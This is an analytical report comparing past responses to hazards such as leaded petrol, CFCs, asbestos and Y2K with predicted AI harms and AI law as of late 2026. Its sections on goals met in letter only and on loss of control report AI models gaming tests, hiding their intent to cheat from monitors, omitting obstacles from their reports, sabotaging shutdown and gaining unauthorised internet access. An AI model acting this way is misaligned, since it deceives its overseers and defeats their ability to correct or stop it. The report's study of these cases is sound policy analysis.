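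The year 2000 problem is a different kind of counterexample. The main bodies coordinating the response were formed only in 1998 and 1999, when many large organisations were already repairing their systems. Institutions that already exist seem to matter most when many governments have to act together, and much less when each owner can solve the problem alone.

The Option Space's full list of conditions is institutions, clear evidence of the cause, harm that crosses borders, aligned political interests and available solutions. With only a few cases, it cannot show which of the five matters most. It chose those cases partly because people in AI governance often mention them. It sensibly describes its conclusions as a rough map, not a predictive model.

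### Changes within a single case

Comparing one case at different times is often more informative than comparing different cases, such as asbestos and the Y2K bug, because the hazard stays the same. General Motors defended leaded petrol while it owned part of Ethyl. It sold its share in 1962, and by the early 1970s it wanted unleaded petrol for its catalytic converters. Needleman's study of lead in children's teeth appeared in 1979, too late to explain the company's change of position.

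DuPont looked for substitutes for CFCs in the late 1970s but largely stopped when the threat of regulation faded after 1980. It resumed when regulation seemed likely again. The basic theory of ozone loss was public throughout. American companies abandoned most uses of asbestos as lawsuits grew, even though a court had struck down the EPA's ban. Meta agreed to strict limits for teenagers a week into a trial against several states.

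In all these examples, companies changed course after the old course became more expensive for them. These cases are the best evidence for the explanation based on who pays. They also show that courts, legislatures and even new equipment can change who pays.

Some changes do not fit so well. Concern for public health drove the EPA's 1973 rule on lead, and the two junior officials who prepared it had no financial stake in the outcome. DuPont announced its complete withdrawal from CFCs nine days after scientists reported ozone loss over the northern mid-latitudes. Evidence can clearly influence decisions, especially when the people who receive it already have much less reason to resist it than they once did.

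### Why the cases cannot settle the question

Only four of the five main cases have a known outcome. Even eight possible explanations, each either present or absent, could combine in 256 ways, and four cases can show at most four of those combinations. The explanations also tend to occur together. The year 2000 problem had a deadline, quick feedback, a known repair and owners who would suffer from a failure, so its success supports all of these explanations about equally. The harm from asbestos took a long time to appear and fell on people with little power, and nobody can say how much each of these factors contributed.

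Knowing how these cases ended can also distort the comparison. The mistaken claim that DuPont already had profitable substitutes may be an example, since the treaty's success makes the conditions before it look more favourable than they were. The comparative studies share some material. The ozone hole appears in the European Environment Agency's collection, AI Impacts' list of warning signs and The Option Space's review, so their agreement about it is weaker evidence than three independent results would be.

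A better study would choose dated warnings at random, define the explanations beforehand and have people rate each case without knowing the outcome. The last step would be difficult, because most experts who know enough about asbestos to rate it also know what happened.

Chance also played a part. Joe Farman, in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone*, credited the progress on CFCs to "good fortune rather than good judgement". The American appeals court upheld the limits on leaded petrol by five votes to four. If one judge had voted the other way, the response would probably have taken longer, and historians might now cite the case as evidence that courts cannot control a technology once an industry depends on it.

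## AI harms that were predicted and what has been done about them

Several AI harms that people predicted have begun to happen. No binding measure has clearly reduced any of them yet, so their response lags can't be measured.

| Predicted harm | Explicit prediction | First clear occurrence | Main response so far | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems that meet the letter of a goal but not its purpose | 1960 | 1994, in a simulation | Testing and monitoring by companies | Unresolved |
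| AI-assisted hacking | 2018 | 2025 | Restricted release of one model | Unresolved |
| Mass-produced deception with GPT-2 | 2019 | None on any scale | Staged release | False alarm |
| Fabricated intimate images | 2018 | 2017 | Removal duties, criminal laws, an EU ban | Unresolved, but too late to prevent |
| Emotional dependence on chatbots | 1976 | 2023 | Lawsuits and state laws | Unresolved |
| Human loss of control over advanced AI | 1960 | None that caused serious harm | Disclosure laws and company controls | Unresolved |

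For decades after the predictions of 1960 and 1976, nobody could have built a system that did much of the harm they described, so most of the time since then does not count as neglect.

### Goals met in letter only

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. The factory might bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine that learned from war games could likewise win on points while sacrificing the country. Wiener thought the danger arose when people described their purpose incompletely and the machine acted too fast for them to correct it. He wrote that people should make certain that the goal they give a machine is "the purpose which we really desire".

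In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei and colleagues gave part of this problem its current name, *reward hacking*. A system hacks its reward when it finds an easy solution that formally maximizes its goal but defeats the designer's intent. They expected reward hacking to become more pressing, because a system may need to be quite sophisticated before it can hack its reward in a dangerous way.

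There were already harmless examples of programs meeting a stated goal in an unintended way. In 1994 the computer scientist Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated creatures that moved quickly, and some became tall and gained speed by falling over. In December 2016 OpenAI described a program it had trained to play a boat-racing game for points. The boat circled in a lagoon, on fire, hitting the same three targets as they reappeared. It never finished the race but scored about 20% more than human players.

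The behaviour has since appeared in paid work. In June 2025 the research group METR, which tests AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 had tampered with the timer when asked to make a program run faster. METR found reward hacking in about 30% of o3's attempts on one set of research tasks, but in under 1% on a larger set, possibly because the model could see the scoring code only in the first. When METR asked o3 ten times whether such behaviour matched what the user wanted, it answered no every time. Incomplete instructions, which Wiener blamed, are only part of the problem if a model can describe the user's purpose correctly and still ignore it.

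Models that learn to cheat on tests may also learn worse behaviour. In November 2025 Anthropic reported an experiment in which a model learned to cheat on programming exercises and then, in about 12% of trials, tried to sabotage code meant for safety research. When Anthropic told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in those exercises, it still cheated, but the worse behaviour largely stopped. Anthropic had given the model documents describing the tricks, so the 12% figure is weak evidence of how often this would happen by accident.

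Companies respond by rewriting the tests and monitoring the models' written reasoning. In March 2025, OpenAI found that a model penalized for writing down its intention to cheat kept cheating but stopped writing the intention down. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that OpenAI's new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than the previous one, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle, such as a missing file, that had blocked their work. The mechanism Wiener described is now routine, but nobody has documented damage on the scale of his examples.

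### Hacking with the help of AI

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) predicted that AI would let hackers target a million people with convincing messages by doing the skilled labour of writing them. Until then, a hacker could send a crude message to a million people or a convincing one to a few. Amodei, one of the paper's 26 authors, worked at OpenAI at the time and now runs Anthropic.

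A 2024 experiment by Fred Heiding and colleagues supports the part of the prediction about messages. They sent deceptive emails to 101 volunteers. About 54% of recipients clicked the link in emails that an AI system had researched and written by itself. The share was the same for emails written by human experts, and 12% for ordinary spam.

The first clear cases of AI doing most of a cyberattack came in 2025. In August, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its programming agent to steal data from at least 17 organizations and extort money from them. In November, it reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the same product against about thirty targets and had broken into a few. The AI did 80 to 90% of the work, but it sometimes invented passwords that did not work, which slowed the attackers.

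Anthropic went further in April 2026 when it withheld its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general sale because of its hacking ability, and gave selected organizations access so that they could fix their software first. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but no clear practical gain in detecting them.

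The restriction was therefore a response to a measured ability as well as to fear. But it gave defenders only about two months before Anthropic put Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general sale on 9 June, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. No law required Anthropic to wait, and whether two months was enough depends on how much software the selected organizations repaired in that time.

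### GPT-2, a warning that looked overdone

Before Mythos, OpenAI had held back GPT-2, a program that continued any text it was given. When OpenAI announced it on 14 February 2019, it published only a small version. It warned that people could use the full model, with 1.5 billion adjustable numbers, to write misleading news, impersonate others and mass-produce spam. Newspapers reported that the model was too dangerous to release. Many researchers thought OpenAI was seeking publicity, and complained that outsiders could not check its claims.

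OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model on 5 November. Two students at Brown University had already released their own copy of the full model in August, and they estimated that reproducing it would cost about $50,000 in computing. OpenAI wrote in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Readers in a survey it cited found the full model's text only slightly more credible than text from the August version.

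Little harm followed the full release either. As with the loosening of the rules after Asilomar, this is good evidence that the delay had not been preventing widespread deception. The warning was a false alarm for GPT-2 itself, but acting on it only delayed researchers by nine months.

Better models did, however, make the predicted misuse practical. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had stopped five covert propaganda campaigns, linked to Russia, China, Iran and an Israeli company, that had used its newer models. None had gained a large audience by using them. OpenAI was early in predicting that models could write propaganda, but it may have overestimated the effect, because getting people to read propaganda is harder than writing it.

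### Fabricated intimate images

In July 2018 the American legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron published a draft of *Deep Fakes*, which warned that anyone with a few photographs of a person would be able to make a convincing fake video of them. They expected people to use such videos for sexual humiliation and blackmail, and to disrupt elections and diplomacy. The sexual harm had already begun by December 2017, when the journalist Samantha Cole reported that an anonymous Reddit user was putting actresses' faces into pornographic films with free software.

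Deepfakes soon did far more sexual harm than political harm. In 2019 the security company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and found that 96% were pornography made without consent. By 2023 schoolchildren were using cheap "nudification" apps to turn ordinary photographs of their classmates into fake nudes.

Legislators first targeted the people who spread AI-generated intimate images. The American Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish such an image without consent, and since May 2026 it has required websites to remove one within 48 hours of a valid request. Removal helps a victim who knows about the image, but classmates or colleagues may already have seen it.

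In late December 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot built into X, began asking it to undress women in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about three million sexualized pictures in 11 days, including roughly 23,000 that appeared to show children. EU legislators, probably in response, added AI systems that generate such material to the list of practices banned outright. The European Commission's *AI Act* page now lists nine such practices. The new ban took effect on 2 December 2026.

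Unlike the earlier laws, this law applies to the makers of the tool as well as to the people who use it. Nobody can know after a few days whether it works. It will be hard to enforce against free software that runs on a home computer, although most teenagers probably use whatever app is easiest to find. Even if the law works, the harm cannot count as prevented, because too many people have already suffered it.

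### Emotional dependence on chatbots

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' statements into questions without understanding them. Although his secretary had watched him build it, she asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum wrote that short contact with a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people", and objected to psychiatrists who hoped to automate therapy. The book only partly counts as an explicit prediction because, although Weizenbaum named the technology, the harm and the cause, his main argument was the moral one that machines should not do certain work even if they can.

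The first widely reported death came in 2023, when a Belgian man killed himself after six weeks of conversation with a chatbot named Eliza. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died in February 2024 after months of attachment to a character on Character.AI. His mother sued the company and Google, and both companies agreed to settle in January 2026. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI in August 2025 over his suicide.

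These cases show that a chatbot can be involved in a death, but not how often chatbots cause deaths. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, and that the same share had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, so each group contained 1.2 million people. Many of those who showed signs of suicidal planning would have been suicidal without ChatGPT, and it may have helped some of them.

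In the best experiment, researchers from MIT and OpenAI followed 981 adults who used ChatGPT for four weeks in 2025. Those who used it most were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. The researchers randomly assigned the type of conversation and whether the chatbot spoke, but not how long people used it, so lonely people may have used it more. Much of the research on social media has the same weakness.

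Legislators have acted faster than they did on social media. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who mention suicide. Companies must also tell users that the chatbot isn't a person if they might think it is, and remind children every three hours to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue. Character.AI stopped open-ended conversations for under-18s in November 2025, before the law took effect. Reminding users that the chatbot is a machine may not do much, since Weizenbaum's secretary knew ELIZA was a program and still asked him to leave the room while she talked to it.

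### Loss of control

Wiener's article also contains an early explicit prediction that people could lose control of their machines. He argued that a machine can do more than what somebody has put into it, because programs that learned to play checkers were already beating their programmers. He warned that people might not understand what a machine was doing until long after it had finished.

No AI system has escaped human control and caused serious harm, but in experiments some models have resisted control in small ways. In 2025 Palisade Research, an American nonprofit, gave models a series of mathematics problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before the end. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 trials. When the instructions told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged it in 7 of 100. The model had no apparent plan to survive and may just have learned to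 finish tasks. The motive matters little to Wiener's argument, because a system that removes obstacles to its goal can treat an off switch as one.

Researchers disagree about how serious the risk is. In May 2023, hundreds of scientists and company leaders, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread through the economy slowly enough for people to keep control with familiar tools such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system can access. Keeping control depends largely on whether those tools still work when a system is better than its supervisors at finding ways around them. Experiments so far do not settle this, because they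 test today's models in artificial settings.

In the most relevant recent incident, a mild one, a research model at OpenAI gained limited internet access in September 2026. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

### What the law requires in December 2026

| Measure | Force | Main duties | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Binding | Document models; assess and reduce serious risks from the most powerful | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
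| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Binding later | Control risks in areas such as hiring, education and medical devices | December 2027 and August 2028 |
| California SB 53 | Binding | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents within 15 days | Since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Binding from January | Register; publish a framework; report incidents within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
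| Illinois audit law | Binding in stages | Register and report incidents; later, publish a framework and pay for a yearly audit | January 2027 and January 2028 |
| Federal testing before release | Voluntary | Let the government examine a model for up to a month | Since June 2026 |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Safety team, outside auditor, internal controls, board review | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 |

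California's law is the weaker successor to SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). It covers *frontier models*, those trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and places its strictest requirements on companies with over $500 million in yearly revenue. These companies write their own safety frameworks, which they must publish, follow and describe truthfully, but the law does not set a level of safety that models must meet. Every three months, the companies must also send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*.

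The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this as the right start, because detailed rules would soon be out of date. The weakness of this approach appeared within a year, when hacks occurred that SB 53 did not cover. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) describes them as the first by rogue AI, including one that involved OpenAI. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, called the narrower coverage a mistake.

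A likely reason is the definition of a reportable incident. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. An AI system that broke into a company and copied its files would usually not count, unless it had also deceived its developer in a way that made a catastrophe more likely. The Illinois bill had the same wording when it passed its first chamber, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* page.

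Newsom responded in September 2026 by ordering state agencies to draw up new safety rules, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). On 18 November his office announced the next steps towards mandatory standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Until agencies finish those standards, only the duties in SB 53 are binding.

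New York's law has a much shorter reporting deadline. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, a developer has 72 hours to report an incident, or 24 if it discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury. On 17 November, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, and EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that another state office has opened the register that large developers must join by 1 January.

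Illinois adds an outside check through a law its governor signed on 6 July 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI. From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). A first violation can cost $1 million and later ones $3 million. The earlier text of the bill barred the auditor and developer from having a financial interest in each other, and barred fees that depended on the result. The auditor judges whether the company complied with the law, including by following its own framework, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass the audit with a dangerous model.

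The EU goes further by requiring developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to reduce serious risks as well as disclose how they handle them. Most of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, but EU legislators have postponed the rules for high-risk uses. The rules now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and education, 16 months later than planned, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, a year later than planned. One reason is that the two European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the technical standards that companies would follow. They had published only one standard by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline. The Commission has not yet requested standards for general-purpose models. It refers companies to a voluntary code of practice, which can help them comply but does not create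 a legal presumption that they have complied.

### What companies have promised

The American federal government has preferred voluntary agreements. An executive order of June 2026 lets officials examine the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release, but developers may decline (Newsday, 2026). On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's name for AI. The accord's terms, all voluntary, include internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). The White House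 has also considered giving the accord legal force (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*).

The accord's first deadline is 31 December 2026. Each company has now agreed that by then it will form a team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the December auditing requirement just by signing a contract with an auditor.

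Some companies have gone beyond the accord. After its September pause, OpenAI cut off live internet access during frontier training and had its strongest models continually test the containment. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it wrote that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. This addresses the second half of Wiener's warning, about machines that act faster than people can intervene, but someone still has to notice the problem and give the order. OpenAI now also requires a review and a *safety case* (a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough) before a model moves from research to use by its staff, and again before release.

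OpenAI and Anthropic have both agreed to outside evaluations. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees access much like that of its own staff. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can demand narrow redactions. In November OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each for a defined set of questions. The four groups publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay. The evaluators at both companies can examine whether a model is dangerous, which the Illinois auditors do not have to do, but no law requires either company to keep them.

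## What the historical record can and cannot tell AI policy

Officials who rely on outside evaluations that AI companies could end are in a similar position to American officials in the 1930s, when the makers of leaded petrol paid for most of the research on it. In other respects, AI looks more like the year 2000 problem or ozone depletion. No single case can serve as the model, because the factors that helped or hindered prevention in the past vary so much from one AI harm to another.

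### AI and the factors from the earlier cases

No AI harm has an agreed deadline like 1 January 2000, and companies hold much of the evidence about these harms. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat, which threatened some users in 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom requested, describes an older case. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled future global warming with 63 to 83% accuracy while the company publicly called such projections uncertain. The report does not assume that AI companies have the same motives, and notes that many have published safety frameworks.

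AI also changes faster than the earlier technologies. Even the quickest of the main responses, the Montreal Protocol on ozone, took 13 years. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), an American law review article, shows how quickly a rule can go out of date. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered a model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost at least $100 million. Analysts projected that the cost of that much computing would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029, so the bill would soon have stopped covering models as large as those it was written for. The bill would have let the state change the computing threshold but not the cost threshold. The Montreal Protocol avoided this problem by letting its members tighten existing limits without ratifying a new treaty.

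Only a few companies build the most capable models, but capability spreads. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, other people can copy and run it, and no government can recall the copies. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) describes how quickly AI spreads as its key difference from nuclear technology, which needs rare materials and complex plants.

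Rivalry between states makes restraint harder. In September 2026 President Trump told the United Nations that whoever wins at AI "wins", as Sinha (2026) reports in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that countries will race to the bottom on safety. They point out that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations, because a reactor accident mainly harms the country that was careless. The comparison is reasonable for a faulty hospital system, but it fits hacking and loss of control badly because the damage could easily cross borders. The essay also leaves out military AI.

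Other factors depend on the harm. The entries below are rough judgements.

| AI harm | Who suffers | When damage shows | Substitute or repair | Nearest past case, and the main difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating on assigned tasks | Mostly customers and developers | Soon, if somebody checks | Better tests and monitoring | Year 2000 problem, but with no known line of code to correct |
| AI-assisted hacking | Owners of software and their customers | Hours to months | Repaired software | Year 2000 problem, but with opponents who adapt |
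| Fabricated intimate images | People in the photographs | Almost at once | Image tools that refuse | CFCs in spray cans, but people can run the harmful version at home |
| Emotional dependence | Users, especially young ones | Months or years | Chatbots with fewer companion features | Social media, but with a more personal product |
| Loss of control | Possibly everyone | Unknown | None that researchers agree on | Ozone layer, but without a measured mechanism |

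Developers lose customers when a model cheats on paid work, so they have a reason to fix it. They lose much less when a stranger uses the model to rob somebody else. Loss of control could hurt developers too, but ozone loss could also have hurt CFC makers, and they kept selling CFCs for years after scientists warned of it.

A safer substitute is easiest to provide where the harmful function is distinct, such as undressing people in photographs. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that this is harder with fraud, because a request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the user wants it for marketing or theft. They would therefore put most of the defence outside the model, in email filters, secure browsers and staff training.

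### How much evidence to demand

Casper and colleagues argue that demanding strong evidence before regulating AI could lead to delays like those over tobacco and fossil fuels. They quote three statements without naming the speakers and ask readers to guess which one is about AI. One is from a doctor who told Congress in 1965 to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In another, from a 1990 paper, Fred Singer calls the science of climate change "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". The one about AI is from a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed SB 1047.

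The similarity between the statements shows only that the argument is easy to misuse. An opponent of the swine flu programme could have used the same words in 1976 and been right.

The better argument in "Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" is that the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose and fund much of the research, and scientists more often study effects that are easy to measure. The paper distinguishes *substantive regulation*, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from *process regulation*, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. The paper accepts that ignorance can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but considers it a reason to adopt process rules at once, because they produce the missing evidence.

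They propose 15 such measures, including a public institute to study AI risks, registration of the most advanced models, risk assessments by outsiders, documented shutdown procedures, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15, while the United States and Britain had each adopted one, the public institute. American states have since enacted versions of several others.

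The other side is less opposed to this than it seems. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors wrote that "highly committal policy" should meet "a high evidentiary standard". Casper and colleagues complain that five of the 17 had company ties that the article did not disclose. The article should have disclosed them, but the ties do not make its argument wrong. Bommasani was also a lead writer of the California report, which recommends outside assessments, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. The report accepts predictions and simulations as evidence, arguing that people can know a nuclear weapon would do great harm without seeing one explode. The remaining dispute is mostly about substantive rules, such as whether a government should block a model's release when no one has yet been hurt.

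History supports the process rules fairly well. Kehoe's rule kept leaded petrol on sale partly because hardly anyone independent was looking for harm. Companies also have a reason not to look, because lawyers advise them that an engineer's written warning may later help the other side in court. In 1998 Congress dealt with this fear by protecting good-faith disclosures about year 2000 faults. Casper and colleagues would instead make the documents compulsory. That seems better when the danger is mainly to people outside the company, since the company then has little reason to volunteer the information.

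Such measures do not guarantee action. In the asbestos case, British officials had a good survey by 1930 but hardly enforced the rules that followed it. If nobody has decided in advance how to respond to a bad test result, a company or a minister can always ask for another test. Some AI companies' safety frameworks set thresholds that are supposed to trigger specific precautions, but these are weak commitments if the company can rewrite them.

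### Speculative risk and resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor object to basing policy on estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules. They argue that neither method works for an AI catastrophe, so the published estimates are personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude.

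Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk *speculative* if its true level might be zero and further research could settle the question. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and later measurements resolved the uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor also consider catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced system does enormous damage by pursuing something its makers did not intend, a speculative risk.

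Calling a risk speculative doesn't settle whether to wait for more research. The danger from CFCs was speculative in 1974, and the gases would have kept accumulating while governments waited.

The two recommend *resilience*, which means preparing now to limit the damage from whatever goes wrong, instead of restricting who may build powerful AI. They would fund research on risks, build early warning systems, protect whistleblowers and help defenders use AI to find faults in their own software. They expect these measures to be useful whichever forecast is correct. They also argue that restrictions could increase the danger by concentrating AI in a few companies. If thousands of services depended on one model, a single flaw could affect them all, much as flaws in Microsoft Windows let worms spread between computers in the 2000s.

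One of their proposals does depend on the forecast. They cautiously favour releasing open models, admit that this could make a superintelligent system harder to control, and advise governments to be ready to change course. Changing course would affect only future releases, because a government cannot withdraw a model that people have already copied.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, disputes six claims from *AI as Normal Technology* in its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Two of them are that society will adopt advanced AI slowly and that people can keep it safe through control alone, without making it share human aims. If adoption is quick, institutions will have less time to adapt, and resilience will be less useful.

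The two sceptics have since clarified their position. In a 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they wrote that resilience also matters for more diffuse harms, and that "AI as Technology" would ideally have been a better title. By November 2026 Bommasani had joined them to found a research organization. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe advanced AI as transformative but expect the pace of human and organizational change to hold it back. They want better evidence about whether AI can speed up its own development, one of the main questions that divide them from their critics.

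### Dependence on infrastructure

Loeb draws a different lesson from the year 2000 problem. He thinks talk of an AI doomsday distracts people from duller dangers, such as technical standards that save money today and cause trouble in thirty years. Banks, telephone companies and the oil and gas industries are already building AI into their operations, so people who refuse to use AI may still depend on it. Bemer made a similar point about computers in 1974, writing that people were "at the mercy of a system that must be fully operational".

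The year 2000 repairs suggest that listing the decisions that now rely on AI would be an inexpensive first step. A hospital or power company could then use its list to test whether staff can still work when the model is unavailable or wrong. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that past disasters are a reason to study whole organizations, since reliable components do not guarantee a safe system.

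AI faults will be harder to find than the Y2K bug, because programmers knew to look for two-digit years, but nobody can search a model for every mistake it might make. The false alarm about chips in lifts and power stations also showed that a system is not likely to fail just because people depend on it. And Loeb separates dull dangers from dramatic ones too sharply, because a misbehaving system would be much harder to switch off if the electricity supply depended on it.

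### Institutions before a trigger event

Governments responded quickly to Chernobyl because an international nuclear agency already existed. Bommasani and colleagues want similar preparation for AI, and argue from the history of the internet that the opportunity to prepare may not last. The early network served a small community whose members trusted one another. In 1988 a student, Robert Morris, released a program meant to count the machines on it, but the program copied itself out of control and compromised 5 to 10% of them within a day. Bommasani and colleagues argue that by the time the internet became commercial, it was too late to build security into its foundations.

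The Internet Governance Project's *A Review of the Draft Report of the California Working Group* (2025) rejects this account as hindsight. In 1975 there was no internet protocol and hardly anyone had a computer at home, so regulators could not have known what to secure. According to the review, they would probably have protected the telephone companies instead. It argues that people can anticipate the effects of such a technology at most three or four years ahead.

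The critics are right about the internet. The final California report still says that researchers had identified the weaknesses "decades" before 1988, although the article it cites is from 1976. But a limit of three or four years is too strict as a general rule. Molina and Rowland could predict damage much further ahead because it depended on chemistry and hardly at all on what people used the spray cans for. Forecasts of emotional dependence or unemployment depend on human habits, so the critics' doubts apply more to them.

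Officials can also prepare without knowing what the next accident will be. An AI regulator would need staff who can test a model, permission to revise its own thresholds, and the legal power to restrict a product, which the Surgeon General lacked in 1925. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* reaches a similar conclusion from nineteenth-century steamboats, for which Congress passed safety laws in 1838, 1852 and 1871. The paper goes too far in claiming that regulation succeeds only with technical expertise, central oversight and room to adapt, since owners repaired most year 2000 computer faults with little central oversight.

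### The charge of panic

Sinha counts at least one outburst of alarm about AI every year since 2023, when an open letter called for a pause in large experiments. He thinks the fear of rogue machines and the hype about AI both rest on misleading metaphors, which draw attention away from more useful regulation. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, by Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, traces the debate about superintelligence to 1990s science fiction, especially the work of Vernor Vinge.

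The number and origin of warnings about AI don't show whether they are false. Norbert Wiener published his warning about losing control of machines in 1960, more than thirty years before Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay on the technological singularity. Some warnings about AI, including the one about hacking, have already come true. Past moral panics are a good reason to be suspicious of vague warnings, but not to dismiss testable ones.

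Sinha's complaint is stronger against warnings that don't explain how the harm would happen. He quotes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, as saying that AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade". As quoted, the statement gives a harm and a date but no mechanism, so it falls short of an explicit prediction. Policymakers can reasonably ask for that explanation before acting.

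### Comparisons with nuclear weapons

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison say that AI is software with many uses, that private companies dominate it, and that inspectors cannot detect it as they can nuclear material. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that the comparison can still provide useful concepts, help people avoid repeating plans that failed, and make ambitious proposals respectable.

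Her main cautionary example is the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under the control of an international body. According to one work in the review, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. Supporters of an AI treaty could learn from this to avoid terms that lock in one country's lead.

Hatz is too generous in suggesting that a warning from a nuclear failure can apply to AI even if the two cases are not closely alike. Differences large enough to stop a nuclear success from carrying over to AI may also stop a failure from doing so. The lesson of the Baruch Plan holds only if China, for example, would see an American proposal on AI much as the Soviet Union saw that plan. This is plausible, but the evidence for it has to come from China today. Hatz does report the general weakness of such history, which is that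 the nuclear age happened only once and nobody can rerun it with different decisions.

Other comparisons need the same care. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses CFCs as a precedent for environmental damage from AI's energy use. Both are externalities, but data centres run on electricity, so their damage is much closer to that of carbon dioxide, which has been harder to control.

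### Failures that allow no second attempt

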